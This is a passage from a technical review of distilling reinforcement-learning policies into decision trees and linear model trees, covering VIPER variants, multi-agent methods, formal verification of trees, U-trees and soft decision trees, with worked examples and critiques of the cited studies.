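Later results suggest that the weights help little without the loop. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) fitted trees of six sizes on three classic control tasks, using only states from the teacher's episodes. Trees trained with VIPER's weights scored lower than trees cloned without weights in 13 of the 18 comparisons and higher in only three. On Pong, a VIPER tree trained only on the teacher's states scored −7.6, compared with 21.0 for full VIPER. A likely reason is that a good teacher rarely gets into trouble, so its episodes contain few critical states to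 weight.

### Charging for the action the tree takes

Li and colleagues also propose a different way to use the Q-function. Instead of giving each state a worst-case weight, they charge the tree for the particular action it chooses. They write the cost with the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is VIPER's loss with the sign reversed. They use the teacher's recorded states, partly because states that only a tree reaches can distort the tree's structure. The tree learner tries to minimise the following sum over those states:

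Σ ( −A(s, tree(s)) + α · [tree(s) ≠ teacher(s)] )

The square bracket is 1 if the tree and teacher disagree and 0 if they agree, and α (unrelated to the α in the chain problem) sets the penalty for disagreement itself. Without the α term, the sum approximates the tree's shortfall only if the tree and teacher visit nearly the same states. A small tree soon reaches different states from the teacher, so penalizing every disagreement helps keep it close to the teacher's path.

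To grow the tree, the learner adds up what each action would cost if the tree used it for every state in a node. Li and colleagues choose splits using the entropy of these costs, which measures how evenly they are spread over the actions. The more obvious rule is to pick the split that most reduces the cost of the lowest-cost action, but if the same action has the lowest cost on both sides of every possible split, no split reduces the cost and the rule can't choose between them. Entropy can still differ between those splits.

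With a limit of seven nodes on cart-pole, trees trained on cost alone had an average return of 112.5, compared with 167.8 for plain cloning and 194.0 for cost and disagreement combined. Some version of the new method did best in 15 of the 18 combinations of task and tree size. But the comparison favours the new method, because four versions of it competed against three rivals and the researchers chose α from five values by looking at the returns.

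The result on Pong is more relevant to explanation. With trees limited to a size of 80, the new method scored about as well as VIPER, and its trees visited states much more like the teacher's. The distance between the tree's and the teacher's distributions of visited states, on a standard measure that is zero if they are identical, was 0.0871 for the new method and 0.3445 for VIPER. This is one game with three runs, but it is consistent with the argument in the previous section that training on the student's states can make a tree play better while describing the teacher less accurately.

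Li and colleagues also compared trees for a commercial fighting game with about 200 input features. When choosing attacks, a tree grown with their method relied mostly on which combination of moves was in progress, while a cloned tree relied on more basic features, such as the distance to the opponent. They consider their tree's account more reasonable because chaining attacks is the best strategy. However, both trees were copies of the same network, and knowing the best strategy doesn't show which features that network responds to. A method that selects tests based on their effect on reward will tend to find such tests even if the network uses something else. Changing these features in the network's input and checking whether its actions change would settle the question.

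*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) multiplies the squared error in each action by a weight based on the return that followed it, so the student copies the teacher most closely where the return was high. This weight doesn't measure how much a mistake would lower the return, because in some situations the return can be high whatever the agent does.

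### Several agents

When agents work as a team, how much one agent's mistake hurts the team depends on what the others do. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adapts VIPER to this setting in two ways. The simpler one, IVIPER, runs VIPER separately for each agent while neural networks control all the others. It weights each state by how much reward the agent would lose by taking its worst action, if the others follow their networks. This works if only one agent will use a tree. If the whole team switches to trees, each tree will have worse partners than the ones it was trained with.

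MAVIPER trains the agents' trees together, and all of them act in the training episodes. The weight is the reward an agent would lose by taking its worst action, averaged over the actions the other agents might take. MAVIPER grows the trees in turn, one level at a time. Before each split, it predicts what every agent's finished tree would do in each training state and removes the states in which too few of the trees would be right. The idea is that one agent's correct action is of little use if its partners get theirs wrong.

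In one test, two defenders have to cover two targets at once so that an adversary can't tell which one is real. Against a range of opponents, MAVIPER's defenders, using trees of depth 4, had a success rate of 0.77, compared with 0.33 for IVIPER's. Leaving out either the new weights or the predictions about partners made the team perform worse.

The two methods also produced different explanations of the same networks. The two MAVIPER defenders each mostly tested features of a different target, while both IVIPER defenders concentrated on the real target. Someone who read only the MAVIPER trees would conclude that the networks had divided the targets between them. That may be true, but joint training rewards trees for working well together, so it could have produced the division itself. Where the division came from doesn't matter for deploying the trees, which is what Milani and colleagues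 wanted to do.

HYDRAVIPER, a successor to MAVIPER, gets similar results much faster (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025, *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*). It averages the Q-functions of all the agents in a team and uses the result to weight one shared table, on which each agent's tree then trains separately. In a task where three agents have to spread out over three targets, HYDRAVIPER took 206 seconds and MAVIPER took 21,189. Their trees did equally well, but neither method matched the networks.

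On a simulated stretch of seven traffic lights in Ingolstadt, however, HYDRAVIPER's depth-4 trees did better than the networks they copied, with an average queue of 19.8 compared with 23.0. The trees must therefore differ from the networks in ways that affect traffic. That is welcome if the trees are meant to replace the networks, but it means they can't accurately describe how the networks control the lights.

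### Proving things about a tree

A tree is easier to verify than a network because it divides the state space into boxes, one per leaf, and the action is the same everywhere in a box. A verifier can work out, one box at a time, what the environment does under that box's action.

The clearest example from Bastani and colleagues is a toy version of Pong with one paddle at the bottom of the screen and walls on the other three sides. They wanted to prove that the 31-node tree never misses the ball. The game can go on forever, so checking it step by step would never finish, and they tried to prove instead that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. Each return counts as a new start, so the ball would keep returning forever.

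They wrote the rules of the game and the tree as a set of conditions of the form "if the state is in this region, the next state is this linear function of it". They then used Z3, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a logical formula, to look for a starting position from which the ball does not return. If Z3 shows that none exists, the tree is safe from all the infinitely many starting positions. If Z3 finds one, that position is a counterexample, and anyone can replay the game from it.

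Z3 found the counterexample mentioned earlier, in which the paddle oscillates near the edge of the screen and may miss. Bastani and colleagues traced it to a region where the tree made a clearly poor choice. They added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked, but this changes the game and doesn't correct the tree. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

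The proof for cart-pole covers much less. It shows that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, under a linear approximation of the physics and from a small range of starting positions. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the ten-step limit matters. Its verifier takes a box containing all the starting states, cuts it along the tree's thresholds, calculates where each piece goes under its leaf's action, and repeats this for every following step. The calculated boxes are slightly too large, so the verifier may report a safe tree as unsafe, but a "safe" verdict is a proof.

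They trained 21 cart-pole trees with VIPER and picked three with nearly perfect returns. All three passed the ten-step check, but none could be proved safe for 200 steps. Simulations confirmed that two of them can fail before step 200. One of the two failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have had about a 0.01% chance of finding a failure.

König and colleagues also repaired trees by training them further on reward, starting from the states that led to failure. On average, this raised the number of steps they could prove safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, though the mean return fell from 496 to 423. These trees had originally learned from reward and weren't copies of a network. Repairing a surrogate this way would make it a less reliable explanation, because its new behaviour would come from the reward, not the teacher.

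Some properties depend on the teacher as well as the tree. A controller is stable if it brings the pole to rest upright, which is a stronger requirement than keeping it from falling. Neither the cart-pole network nor its tree was stable, since their reward didn't require it. Bastani and colleagues had to replace the network with a teacher from classical control theory to get a tree they could prove stable.

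### Checking small changes in the input

When the rules of the environment are unknown, as in Atari Pong, a verifier can still check robustness. A policy is robust at a state with radius ε if changing every feature by up to ε never changes its action. For a tree, the largest such radius is the distance to the nearest leaf with a different action, found by solving a simple optimisation problem for each of those leaves.

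Bastani and colleagues calculated the radius at five Pong states. Each state took under 2.9 seconds with the 769-node tree and 36 to 40 seconds with DAgger's larger tree. They also ran Reluplex, then a leading tool for verifying neural networks, on a network that took the same seven features as input. Four of the states took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the fifth was still unfinished after an hour. The tree had copied a different network, so the experiment compares the speed of checking trees and networks but doesn't show whether the Pong teacher was robust.

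Those timings are from 2018, and tools for verifying networks have improved since. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes checks of a single decision as the most mature part of the field. Newer tools bound a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs, and they handle large numbers of checks better than exact solvers do. One tool took 32 seconds to map about three-quarters of the region in which a cart-pole network violated a given requirement. Checking single decisions directly on the network is therefore increasingly practical, and it removes the need to show that a surrogate matches the network. Checks over many steps remain difficult, and trees still have their clearest advantage there.

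### From the tree to the teacher

A proof that a tree is safe applies to the network only if the two choose the same action in every state the tree can reach from the starting positions covered by the proof. High agreement isn't enough, because the network could make a fatal choice in one of the few states where they differ.

A failure of the tree is more informative, because someone can replay it with the network in control. If the network fails too, the fault is real. If the network succeeds, as in toy Pong, the tree misdescribes it in that situation. Bastani and colleagues add that they could not know whether the toy Pong network had other faults, and neither the tree's counterexample nor the proof for the repaired tree could show this.

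*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, the June 2026 study that cloned a team of communicating agents, also measured how well verified properties carry over to the networks. In its main experiment, five simulated drones exchange messages while searching for three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. The trees matched the networks on only 78.2% of held-out decisions when given the raw observations, but on 97.9% when given 50 features designed for the task, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received from neighbours. Each drone's tree had about 1,800 tests and a depth of 15.

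The researchers translated the trees into a probabilistic model and used PRISM, a program that calculates how likely different outcomes are in such a model. All five drones together have too many possible states to check, so PRISM calculated the collision risk for each pair and the researchers added up the ten results. They represented the other drones with a statistical model based on recorded episodes. Sixteen of the 18 required properties held, including all five safety properties. The calculated probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The drones had a 43.8% probability of capturing all three targets, which failed the requirement to do so in at least half of episodes, and they didn't specialise in different roles as much as required.

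The study also gives a worst-case bound for the original networks: their collision probability is at most the trees' probability plus Tε, where T is the episode length and ε is the disagreement rate. Here Tε is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, so the bound is uninformative, since no probability can exceed 1. For the bound to guarantee a collision risk below 1%, the disagreement rate would have to be below 0.0035%, which is 600 times lower than it was.

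The researchers therefore ran the networks themselves for 10,000 simulated episodes. The networks collided in 0.2% of episodes, close to the 0.3% calculated from the trees. They captured all three targets in 48.2%, 4.4 percentage points more than the trees' figure. The location of the disagreements helps to explain why the safety figures matched better. About 68% occurred where a drone had at least three neighbours in communication range, and only 7% where another drone was close enough to make a collision likely.

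The evidence about the networks' safety comes from the simulations, which the researchers could have run without any trees. The calculated probabilities would matter more if the trees controlled the drones, though even then they would depend on the statistical model of the other drones. The trees can also help an auditor see which conditions lead to danger. A tree with 1,800 tests is too large to read, so the researchers suggest extracting only the paths that end in collision-prone leaves, which gives subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes.

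## Copying action values with linear model trees

VIPER uses the teacher's Q-function to decide where a tree should be accurate, but the finished tree outputs only an action. A tree trained on soft labels can predict the Q-values, which show how much better one action is than another. Readers can then distinguish a choice between nearly equal actions from one that decides the episode's outcome.

Liu and colleagues built such a surrogate, the linear model U-tree, in 2018. The problem is that an agent chooses actions by how their Q-values rank, while the tree learns to predict the values themselves.

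### Accurate values in the wrong order

Suppose a teacher rates two actions almost equally, and two trees try to copy the ratings:

| | Value of left | Value of right | Mean squared error | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100.0 | 100.4 | – | right |
| Tree A | 100.3 | 100.1 | 0.09 | left |
| Tree B | 90.0 | 95.0 | 64.6 | right |

Tree A estimates the action values far more accurately than Tree B but picks the wrong action. Tree B picks the right action, although both of its estimates are wrong and exaggerate the difference between the values.

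Tree A's mistake is small, since its action is only 0.4 worse than the teacher's according to the teacher's Q-values. In general, if a tree's values are never off by more than e, the action it selects is at most 2e worse than the teacher's, because its estimate can be e too high for its own action and e too low for the teacher's. These losses add up along the tree's path, as in the analysis behind VIPER, so over T steps the tree's return is at most 2eT below the teacher's. With e = 0.3 and 200 steps, that allows a loss of 120 out of 200. The bound also assumes that the teacher's Q-values are correct and that the tree is accurate in every state it reaches, and a low average error on recorded data doesn't guarantee either.

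The best action's value is often only slightly higher than the second-best action's. For the Atari game Seaquest, *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports an average gap of about 0.04 between the two, while the average state value was about 15. At that value, a surrogate accurate to within 1% can be off by 0.15, almost four times the gap.

*Policy Distillation* (2015) shows the effect in neural networks that copied a DQN on four Atari games. Students trained to minimise the squared error in the Q-values played worse than students trained on the teacher's choices, because small differences between actions add little to the squared error. The method that worked best divides the Q-values by 0.01 and turns them into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each number and scales the results to sum to 1. With two actions, a gap of 0.04 then becomes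 probabilities of 98% and 2%. The shared level of 15 cancels out, so the student learns the order of the actions well, but its outputs no longer show the value of the state.

### How the linear model U-tree works

McCallum introduced U-trees in 1996 to let an agent learn a Q-function in tree form from reward. A 1998 version by Uther and Veloso handles continuous features such as speed, with one constant value per leaf. Liu and colleagues replaced the constants with linear functions and trained the tree on a network's Q-values instead of reward. A tree with constant leaves can only approximate a slope in steps, so a tree with linear leaves usually needs far fewer splits.

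The method grows a separate tree for each action. In a leaf of the tree for action a, the predicted value is

Q(s, a) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_J x_J

where x₁ to x_J are the features of the state and the weights w belong to that leaf. To act, the surrogate sends the state down every tree and takes the action with the highest prediction. Training works as follows:

1. The learner collects a batch of transitions. Each one records a state, the action taken, the reward, the next state and the teacher's Q-value for that action.
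2. Each transition goes down the tree for its action and joins the data in the leaf it reaches.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the leaf's weights to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the teacher's values.
4. If this improves the fit too little, the learner tries splitting the leaf. It keeps the split that leaves the least variance in the teacher's values on the two sides, which is the variance test.
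5. The new leaves start with their parent's weights and continue training. A leaf splits at most once per batch.

The variance test was designed for trees with constant leaves and suits linear leaves less well. Suppose states are spread evenly along a feature, and the value rises steadily from 0 to 8 as the feature goes from 0 to 8, then falls steadily to 6 as the feature goes from 8 to 10. Splitting at 8 would let two straight lines fit perfectly. The variance test instead splits at about 4.3, partway along the rising line, because this makes the values within each group most similar. Fitting the bend at 8 then takes another split. Liu and colleagues also tried choosing splits by how much they improved the linear fit, but decided against this because earlier work had found the resulting trees harder to understand.

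### Stored experience and live play

Liu and colleagues trained their trees on two kinds of data. In experience training, they kept every state and action from the DQN's own training, including early episodes when it played badly, and used the finished network to compute the Q-values. In active play, the finished network played and the tree learned from the transitions as they arrived. The share of random actions fell from 100% to zero during the run, so the data also included some states that good play would avoid. Active play doesn't require records of the DQN's training, which people outside the developer's team often can't get.

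Both regimes label moves with the finished network's values, so even a bad move from early training gets an up-to-date label. They differ in which states make up the data, and therefore in where the tree is most accurate.

Each transition has a label only for the action taken, which is a weakness of the scheme. As random actions become rarer during active play, the tree for an action gets almost no new data from states where the network rarely chooses that action. Its predictions there depend on older data or on other states in the same leaf. These predictions matter because the main reason to copy values is to compare the chosen action with the rejected one. A DQN computes the values of all actions at once, so labelling every action in every state would have taken almost no extra computation.

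### Three games

The experiments covered cart-pole, Mountain Car (a weak car in a valley) and Flappy Bird (a bird that must fly between pipes). In Flappy Bird, the network's input is four consecutive images of 80 × 80 pixels. In Mountain Car, each step gives a reward of −1 and an episode stops after 200 steps, so a return of −200 means the car never reached the goal.

The baselines included CART and M5, a tree learner from 1992 that grows a large tree and then prunes it. M5 had two versions, one with constant leaves and one with linear leaves. CART and M5 are batch methods, which fit a whole stored dataset at once. The table gives the root mean squared error in the Q-values, the number of leaves and the average return over 100 games.

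| Game and teacher's return | Surrogate | Error | Leaves | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, −126.43 | CART | 0.548 | 1,772 | −157.19 |
| | M5, constant leaves | 0.366 | 780 | −200.00 |
| | M5, linear leaves | 0.236 | 240 | −178.72 |
| | U-tree, stored experience | 0.944 | 621 | −154.57 |
| | U-tree, active play | 1.015 | 453 | −149.91 |
| Cart-pole, 175.52 | CART | 34.4 | 55,531 | 100.52 |
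| | M5, constant leaves | 48.8 | 615 | 65.59 |
| | M5, linear leaves | 37.2 | 155 | 49.99 |
| | U-tree, stored experience | 27.4 | 658 | 145.80 |
| | U-tree, active play | 43.8 | 416 | 147.91 |
| Flappy Bird, 123.42 | CART | 0.036 | 700 | 79.13 |
| | M5, constant leaves | 0.041 | 226 | 42.14 |
| | M5, linear leaves | 0.030 | 413 | 78.26 |
| | U-tree, stored experience | 0.043 | 579 | 97.62 |
| | U-tree, active play | 0.050 | 229 | 103.32 |

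The U-tree had the best return in every game. FIMT, an existing method that also learns from a stream of data, had larger errors than the U-tree in Mountain Car and cart-pole and played much worse. A continuous U-tree that learned from reward without a teacher never reached the goal in Mountain Car and scored only 20.93 in cart-pole.

Mountain Car was the clearest example of a more accurate tree getting a lower return. M5 with linear leaves had a quarter of the U-tree's error on the same stored experience (0.236 against 0.944), but its car took about 179 steps on average, compared with about 155 for the U-tree and 126 for the teacher.

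### Coverage and optimality

Liu and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between matching the network over a large part of the state space (coverage) and matching it in the states that matter most for the return (optimality). Batch methods fit all the stored experience equally, including the network's early mistakes. The U-tree updates as data arrives, so it fits the latest transitions more closely, and these come from a network that already plays well. In their account, FIMT follows the latest data so closely that its leaves never learn good linear functions. Puiutta and Veith repeat this explanation in their survey as the likely one.

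The results from active play offer some support for the idea that early blunders are the problem. Active play leaves those blunders out, and the U-tree's return rose in all three games. In Mountain Car and cart-pole, this took only 30,000 transitions, compared with 150,000 and 70,000 for stored experience. But the gains were small, closing 17% of the remaining gap to the teacher in Mountain Car, 7% in cart-pole and 22% in Flappy Bird.

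Coverage can't explain why CART did so much better than M5 with linear leaves, since both are batch methods that fit the same experience equally. CART earned twice as much as M5 in cart-pole, and its Mountain Car return of −157.19 was almost as good as the U-tree's −154.57.

A difference in design may explain more. The U-tree has one tree per action, while the CART baseline was a single tree with the action as an extra input, and M5 apparently learned from the same table. In a single tree with constant leaves, two actions get different values only if some split on the path tests the action. The choice of action often changes the value far less than the state does, so these splits reduce the error very little. A small or heavily pruned tree will leave many of them out, and the two actions then tie exactly. With linear leaves the action can have its own weight, but the same action then has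 the highest value everywhere in the leaf. This would fit the results for the three batch trees, among which CART had the most leaves and the best return in every game.

That is an inference from the table, and a simple experiment could test it. Liu and colleagues considered batch methods inapplicable to active play, but an experimenter could save 30,000 live transitions to a file and train M5 on them, with one tree per action. If M5 still played badly, neither the early blunders nor the single tree would explain it. Shuffling the stored experience before giving it to the U-tree would show how much favoring recent data helps.

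### Reading the tree

Liu and colleagues read their trees in two main ways. They calculate how much influence each feature has, and they extract rules for typical situations. When a node N splits on feature f, the feature's influence there is

Inf = (1 + w_f² / Σ wⱼ²) · (var_N − Σ share_c · var_c)

The right-hand bracket is the variance of the Q-values in the node minus the average variance in its children, weighted by each child's share of the data. The left-hand bracket, between 1 and 2, increases the influence of a feature that also has a large weight in the node's linear function. Suppose the variance is 50 before a split on velocity, and the children hold 60% and 40% of the data with variances of 20 and 10. The split reduces the variance by 50 − (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10) = 34. If the weights for velocity and position are 3 and 1, the left-hand bracket is 1.9 and the influence is 34 × 1.9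 = 64.6. Velocity's total influence is the sum over all the nodes that split on it.

In Mountain Car, velocity scored 377 and position 171. In cart-pole, the pole's angle scored highest, at about 30,500, followed by the cart's velocity (8,100), the cart's position (7,200) and the velocity of the pole's tip (3,000). Liu and colleagues note that the top features match the common understanding of these tasks.

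However, the formula measures what a state's value depends on, which can differ from what the choice of action depends on. For example, a teacher might have Q(left) = 10x − v and Q(right) = 10x + v, where x and v vary over similar ranges. Nearly all the variance comes from x, so x gets nearly all the influence, but the teacher goes right whenever v is positive, regardless of x. In cart-pole, a badly tilted pole lowers the value of both pushes, which would raise the angle's influence whether or not the angle affects which push is chosen. Measuring each feature's influence on the difference between the two action values would better show what the network's choices depend on.

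Each extracted rule lets readers compare actions by giving a range for every feature and the average Q-value of each action within those ranges. In one Mountain Car rule, the car has almost stopped while climbing the left slope. Pushing right has the highest value, −29.4, because the car can now gather speed downhill. In another, the car is still moving left quickly near the top, and pushing left is best at −25.2 because the car gains more height for the final run. But the rules omit the linear functions that the tree uses to choose actions, so the best action can change within a rule's ranges without the rule showing it.

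For Flappy Bird, Liu and colleagues marked the pixels with above-average influence. Most of these pixels lay where the bird usually flies, and most splits used the most recent image. *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses trees that work with whole objects instead of single pixels.

These trees are too large for anyone to understand as a whole. The cart-pole tree from active play has about 416 leaves with five numbers each, or about 2,080 numbers before counting the thresholds, for a task that a three-node tree can solve. The Flappy Bird tree has 229 leaves with 6,400 pixel weights each, or almost 1.5 million numbers. A person can still follow the decisions one state at a time, by taking one path through each action's tree and comparing the linear functions at the leaves.

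### A harder test of U-trees

Green and Sheppard (2024) tested U-trees with active play on cart-pole, Mountain Car and Acrobot in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*. For each task, they trained two DQNs to similar returns and measured how much random noise could be added to each network's Q-values before its return dropped. They call the network that tolerated more noise the more robust one. Results were very poor when new leaves inherited their parent's weights, as in the original method, so they started each new leaf from small random weights.

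In cart-pole, where episodes lasted up to 500 steps, both networks reached the maximum return of 500. Trees that copied the more robust network scored between 54 and 75. Trees that copied the less robust one scored between 15 and 19, no better than the 21 scored by random pushes. Pruning the trees after training often made them smaller and more accurate but did not make them play better. For the less robust cart-pole network, pruning cut the number of leaves from 121 to 64 and the median error from 3.30 to 1.20, but the return fell from 19.4 to 17.3.

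Green and Sheppard suggest that the trees reach states where the less robust network never learned a reliable policy. This is plausible because active play records only the states reached while the network is choosing the actions. A DAgger loop would add the states that the trees reach, but its labels would be only as accurate as the network's values in those states.

The wrong-order problem is another possible explanation. A tree's errors act like noise on the Q-values, so a network that tolerates more noise should also be easier to copy. By Green and Sheppard's thresholds, the two cart-pole networks could tolerate noise of up to roughly 0.45 and 0.24 in either direction. The trees' median errors were well above these limits, at least 1.3 and 1.1.

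Mountain Car shows that large errors can also be harmless. Trees that copied the less robust network had median errors of 131 to 158 and never reached the goal. Trees that copied the more robust one had median errors of 462 to 497, yet their returns were between −153 and −156, not far from the network's −141. Large errors can be harmless because an error that shifts the values of all actions equally doesn't change their order. But with a cost of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a true Q-value in this task must lie between −100 and 0. An error above 100 means that the network's value, the trees' prediction or both fall outside that range, as happened in at least half of the test transitions. Such values can't be read as forecasts of reward, even though the better trees played well.

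### Linear trees that copy actions

Later studies mostly kept the linear leaves but copied the action instead of its value. This suits continuous controls, such as the force of a thruster, because there is no short list of Q-values to compare. In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) copied a PPO network that docks a ship in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. The network sets the forces of three thrusters and the angles of two of them. A single tree with 681 leaves predicted all five controls, with average errors of 8% to 9% of each control's range. When the tree steered, it hit an obstacle about 3% more often than the network did.

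The tree was mainly meant, however, to run alongside the network and explain each action in real time. Because the network stays in control, the tree's errors can't build up, and a sudden disagreement between the two could alert a supervisor. Each feature's share of the credit for an action is its weight in the current leaf times its value, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all such products. A feature whose value is zero therefore gets no credit, however large its weight.

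Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, made the trees smaller by fixing the order in which they could test features, starting with the ship's position and heading relative to the berth, then obstacles, then speeds. An ordered tree with 100 leaves had average errors of 1.8% to 2.7%, compared with 3.8% to 7.8% for an unordered tree with 467 leaves. Using knowledge of the task thus made the tree smaller and more accurate, but the order reflects how engineers think about guidance and may differ from how the network uses its inputs.

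The same paper distinguishes models that a person can understand as a whole from those that can be understood only part by part, and puts all the docking trees in the second group. The credit shares also ignore the tests on the path to the leaf. If a tree selects a leaf because an obstacle is close, but the function in that leaf depends only on speed, speed gets all the credit.

Two methods from 2026 need far fewer linear functions. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) replaces the tree with a set of reference points, each with its own linear function. Every state uses the function of the nearest point. The method adds points where the teacher's Q-function gives the surrogate's actions the lowest values. On a version of Mountain Car with continuous force, surrogates with an average of six functions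 earned a return of 90.8, compared with the teacher's 93.7. The method used 56 functions on Lunar Lander and 117 on a walking robot, where the surrogate still lost more than a quarter of the return.

One Mountain Car run ended with only three functions, which a person can read. Around the valley floor, the rule is

force = 39.9 × velocity − 1.85 × position − 1.57

At position −0.573, a car at rest gets a force of −0.51, which pushes it left. At the same position, a car moving right at 0.03 gets a force of +0.69, which pushes it in the direction it is already moving. High on the left slope, another function reverses the push, and on the right slope the force is a constant 1.

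Using the Q-function to place the points made these surrogates smaller. When Deproost and colleagues placed the points at random instead, the surrogates needed about two to three times as many functions for similar returns on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, the walking robot, they used more functions and still had a lower return. But the method targets states with low values, not states where the surrogate's action is much worse than the teacher's. A state can have a low value whatever the agent does, so some of the extra functions may be added where the surrogate was already choosing well.

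*ORCAID* again uses trees, with weighted sums of features in the tests and linear functions in the leaves. It scores each split by the error left after fitting linear functions on both sides, so it would favour the bend at 8 in the invented example. It then merges neighbouring leaves that a single function can cover. On continuous Mountain Car, two rules matched the teacher's return.

Cubist, a rule learner descended from M5, was *ORCAID*'s closest competitor across nine control tasks. It copied actions rather than action values, trained in a DAgger loop, and kept most of the teacher's return on most tasks. This makes it less likely that batch learning itself caused M5's poor play in 2018. The study assessed readability by counting parameters and asking six language models to rate the rules, and left tests with human readers for later.

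## Soft decision trees and differences between runs

CART and the linear model U-tree both grow greedily, one split at a time. With a soft decision tree, the researcher fixes the size of the tree in advance, and gradient descent adjusts every test and every leaf together, as it would the weights of a network. Gradient descent works only if the output changes smoothly with the weights, so each node sends a state down both branches, with a probability for each, rather than down only one.

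### How a soft tree works

The best-known version comes from Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, who wanted to explain image classifiers. Each node calculates a weighted sum of the features of the input x and turns it into the probability of taking the right-hand branch:

p(x) = σ(β(w · x + b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Each node has its own weights w and bias b. The sigmoid function σ gives nearly 1 for large positive sums, nearly 0 for large negative ones and exactly one half for zero. A larger β moves the branch probabilities closer to 0 or 1 unless the sum is zero. The path probability of a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities on the way to it. Each leaf holds one probability per action (or per class, for a classifier), and these probabilities do not depend on the input.

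Training compares the leaves with the teacher's output. If the teacher gives action k the probability T(k), leaf ℓ gives it Q(ℓ, k), and P(ℓ, x) is the leaf's path probability, the loss is

loss(x) = − Σ P(ℓ, x) · Σ T(k) log Q(ℓ, k)

where the outer sum runs over leaves and the inner one over actions. The inner sum with its minus sign is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the leaf's probabilities equal the teacher's. Gradient descent can lower the loss by correcting a leaf, or by changing the nodes so that the state goes to a leaf that already fits. (The formula printed in the paper takes a further logarithm of the double sum. That sum is negative and has no logarithm, so the version here follows the paper's description in words.)

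### One state through a small tree

Take state 9 from the ten-state cart-pole table, with a pole angle of 0.06 and an angular velocity of −0.25. The invented teacher pushes right there, but only just. Here is a soft tree of depth 2 with made-up weights and β = 1:

| Node | Weighted sum | Value for state 9 | Probability of right-hand branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 50 × angle + 10 × velocity | 0.5 | 0.62 |
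| Lower left | 10 × velocity + 1 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Lower right | 40 × angle − 1 | 1.4 | 0.80 |

Multiplying along the branches gives the four path probabilities:

| Leaf (branches taken) | Path probability | Leaf's probability of pushing right |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.38 × 0.82 = 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Left, right | 0.38 × 0.18 = 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Right, left | 0.62 × 0.20 = 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Right, right | 0.62 × 0.80 = 0.50 | 0.95 |

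The average of the leaves, weighted by path probability, gives a 59% chance of pushing right, while the most probable leaf alone gives 95%. Frosst and Hinton use the most probable leaf as the tree's answer because its explanation is just the list of tests on one path, whereas the average depends on every node in the tree. They found the average only slightly more accurate. In this state, however, only the average shows that the choice is close.

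If the teacher's probability of pushing right is 0.55, the cross-entropy is 1.38 at the last leaf and 0.69 at the one before it. Gradient descent will adjust the lower right node to send more of this state to the leaf with 0.60, and will lower the last leaf's 0.95 towards 0.55.

Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for uneven splits because some nodes got stuck sending nearly all their inputs one way. For a node that sends an average share α of its inputs to the right, the penalty is proportional to −½ log α − ½ log(1 − α). This expression is 0.69 for an even split and 2.31 for a 1-to-99 split. They halve the penalty at each level down, so it is strongest at the top. The penalty is reasonable for classifying ten roughly equally common digits, but less so for control. It discourages a test at the top of the tree that picks out the 1% of states where the pole is about to fall, even though that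 test might be the most useful one for the reader.

### From digits to Mario

On handwritten digits, a soft tree of depth 8 classified 94.45% of test images correctly when trained on the true labels alone. Training it on a neural network's predictions as well as the labels raised this to 96.76%, about halfway to the network's own 99.21%. Each node's weights can be viewed as an image. One node near the bottom of a smaller tree only has to separate 3s from 8s, and the two areas where extra ink would turn a 3 into an 8 stand out in its image.

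Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) brought the method to reinforcement learning by fitting soft trees to a deep network that plays a Mario game. They then inspected the weights at each node to find which parts of the input led to which action probabilities during an episode. In a 2025 talk, *When RL and Control meet*, team member Nowé presents the work as a way to see which regions of the state are important. However, the weights only show which regions are important to the tree, not to the network.

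A soft tree also has many numbers to read. With R features and O actions, a tree of depth d has (R + 1)(2ᵈ − 1) + O · 2ᵈ of them. For cart-pole at depth 3, this gives 51 numbers. For LunarLander, which has eight features and four actions, it gives 199 at depth 4 and 1,655 at depth 7. Even a single path at depth 7 has seven tests with nine numbers each.

### Cascading trees

The cascading decision tree, introduced in *CDT*, reduces this number by sharing work between branches. The motivating example is a hand-written controller for LunarLander, which first calculates two quantities, roughly how much to turn and how much to hover, and then tests them to pick an engine. A single ordinary tree for this controller repeats the engine tests in many branches.

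A cascading tree separates computing features from choosing actions. The state first goes through a feature tree, whose leaves contain weighted sums that combine the original features into a few new ones. A decision tree then tests only the new features and gives the action probabilities. Both are soft trees, and gradient descent trains them together.

On LunarLander, a cascading tree with two new features and two parts of depth 3 matched 90.4% of the teacher's actions with 244 parameters, while a soft tree of depth 6 matched 88.7% with 823. But the new features have no names, so to understand a test such as "feature 1 is below 0.3", the reader has to work out what feature 1 measures, which depends on the leaf that the state reached in the feature tree. This is easy in cart-pole, where the new features are close to the familiar weighted sum of angle and angular velocity, but much harder in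 LunarLander, which has eight inputs.

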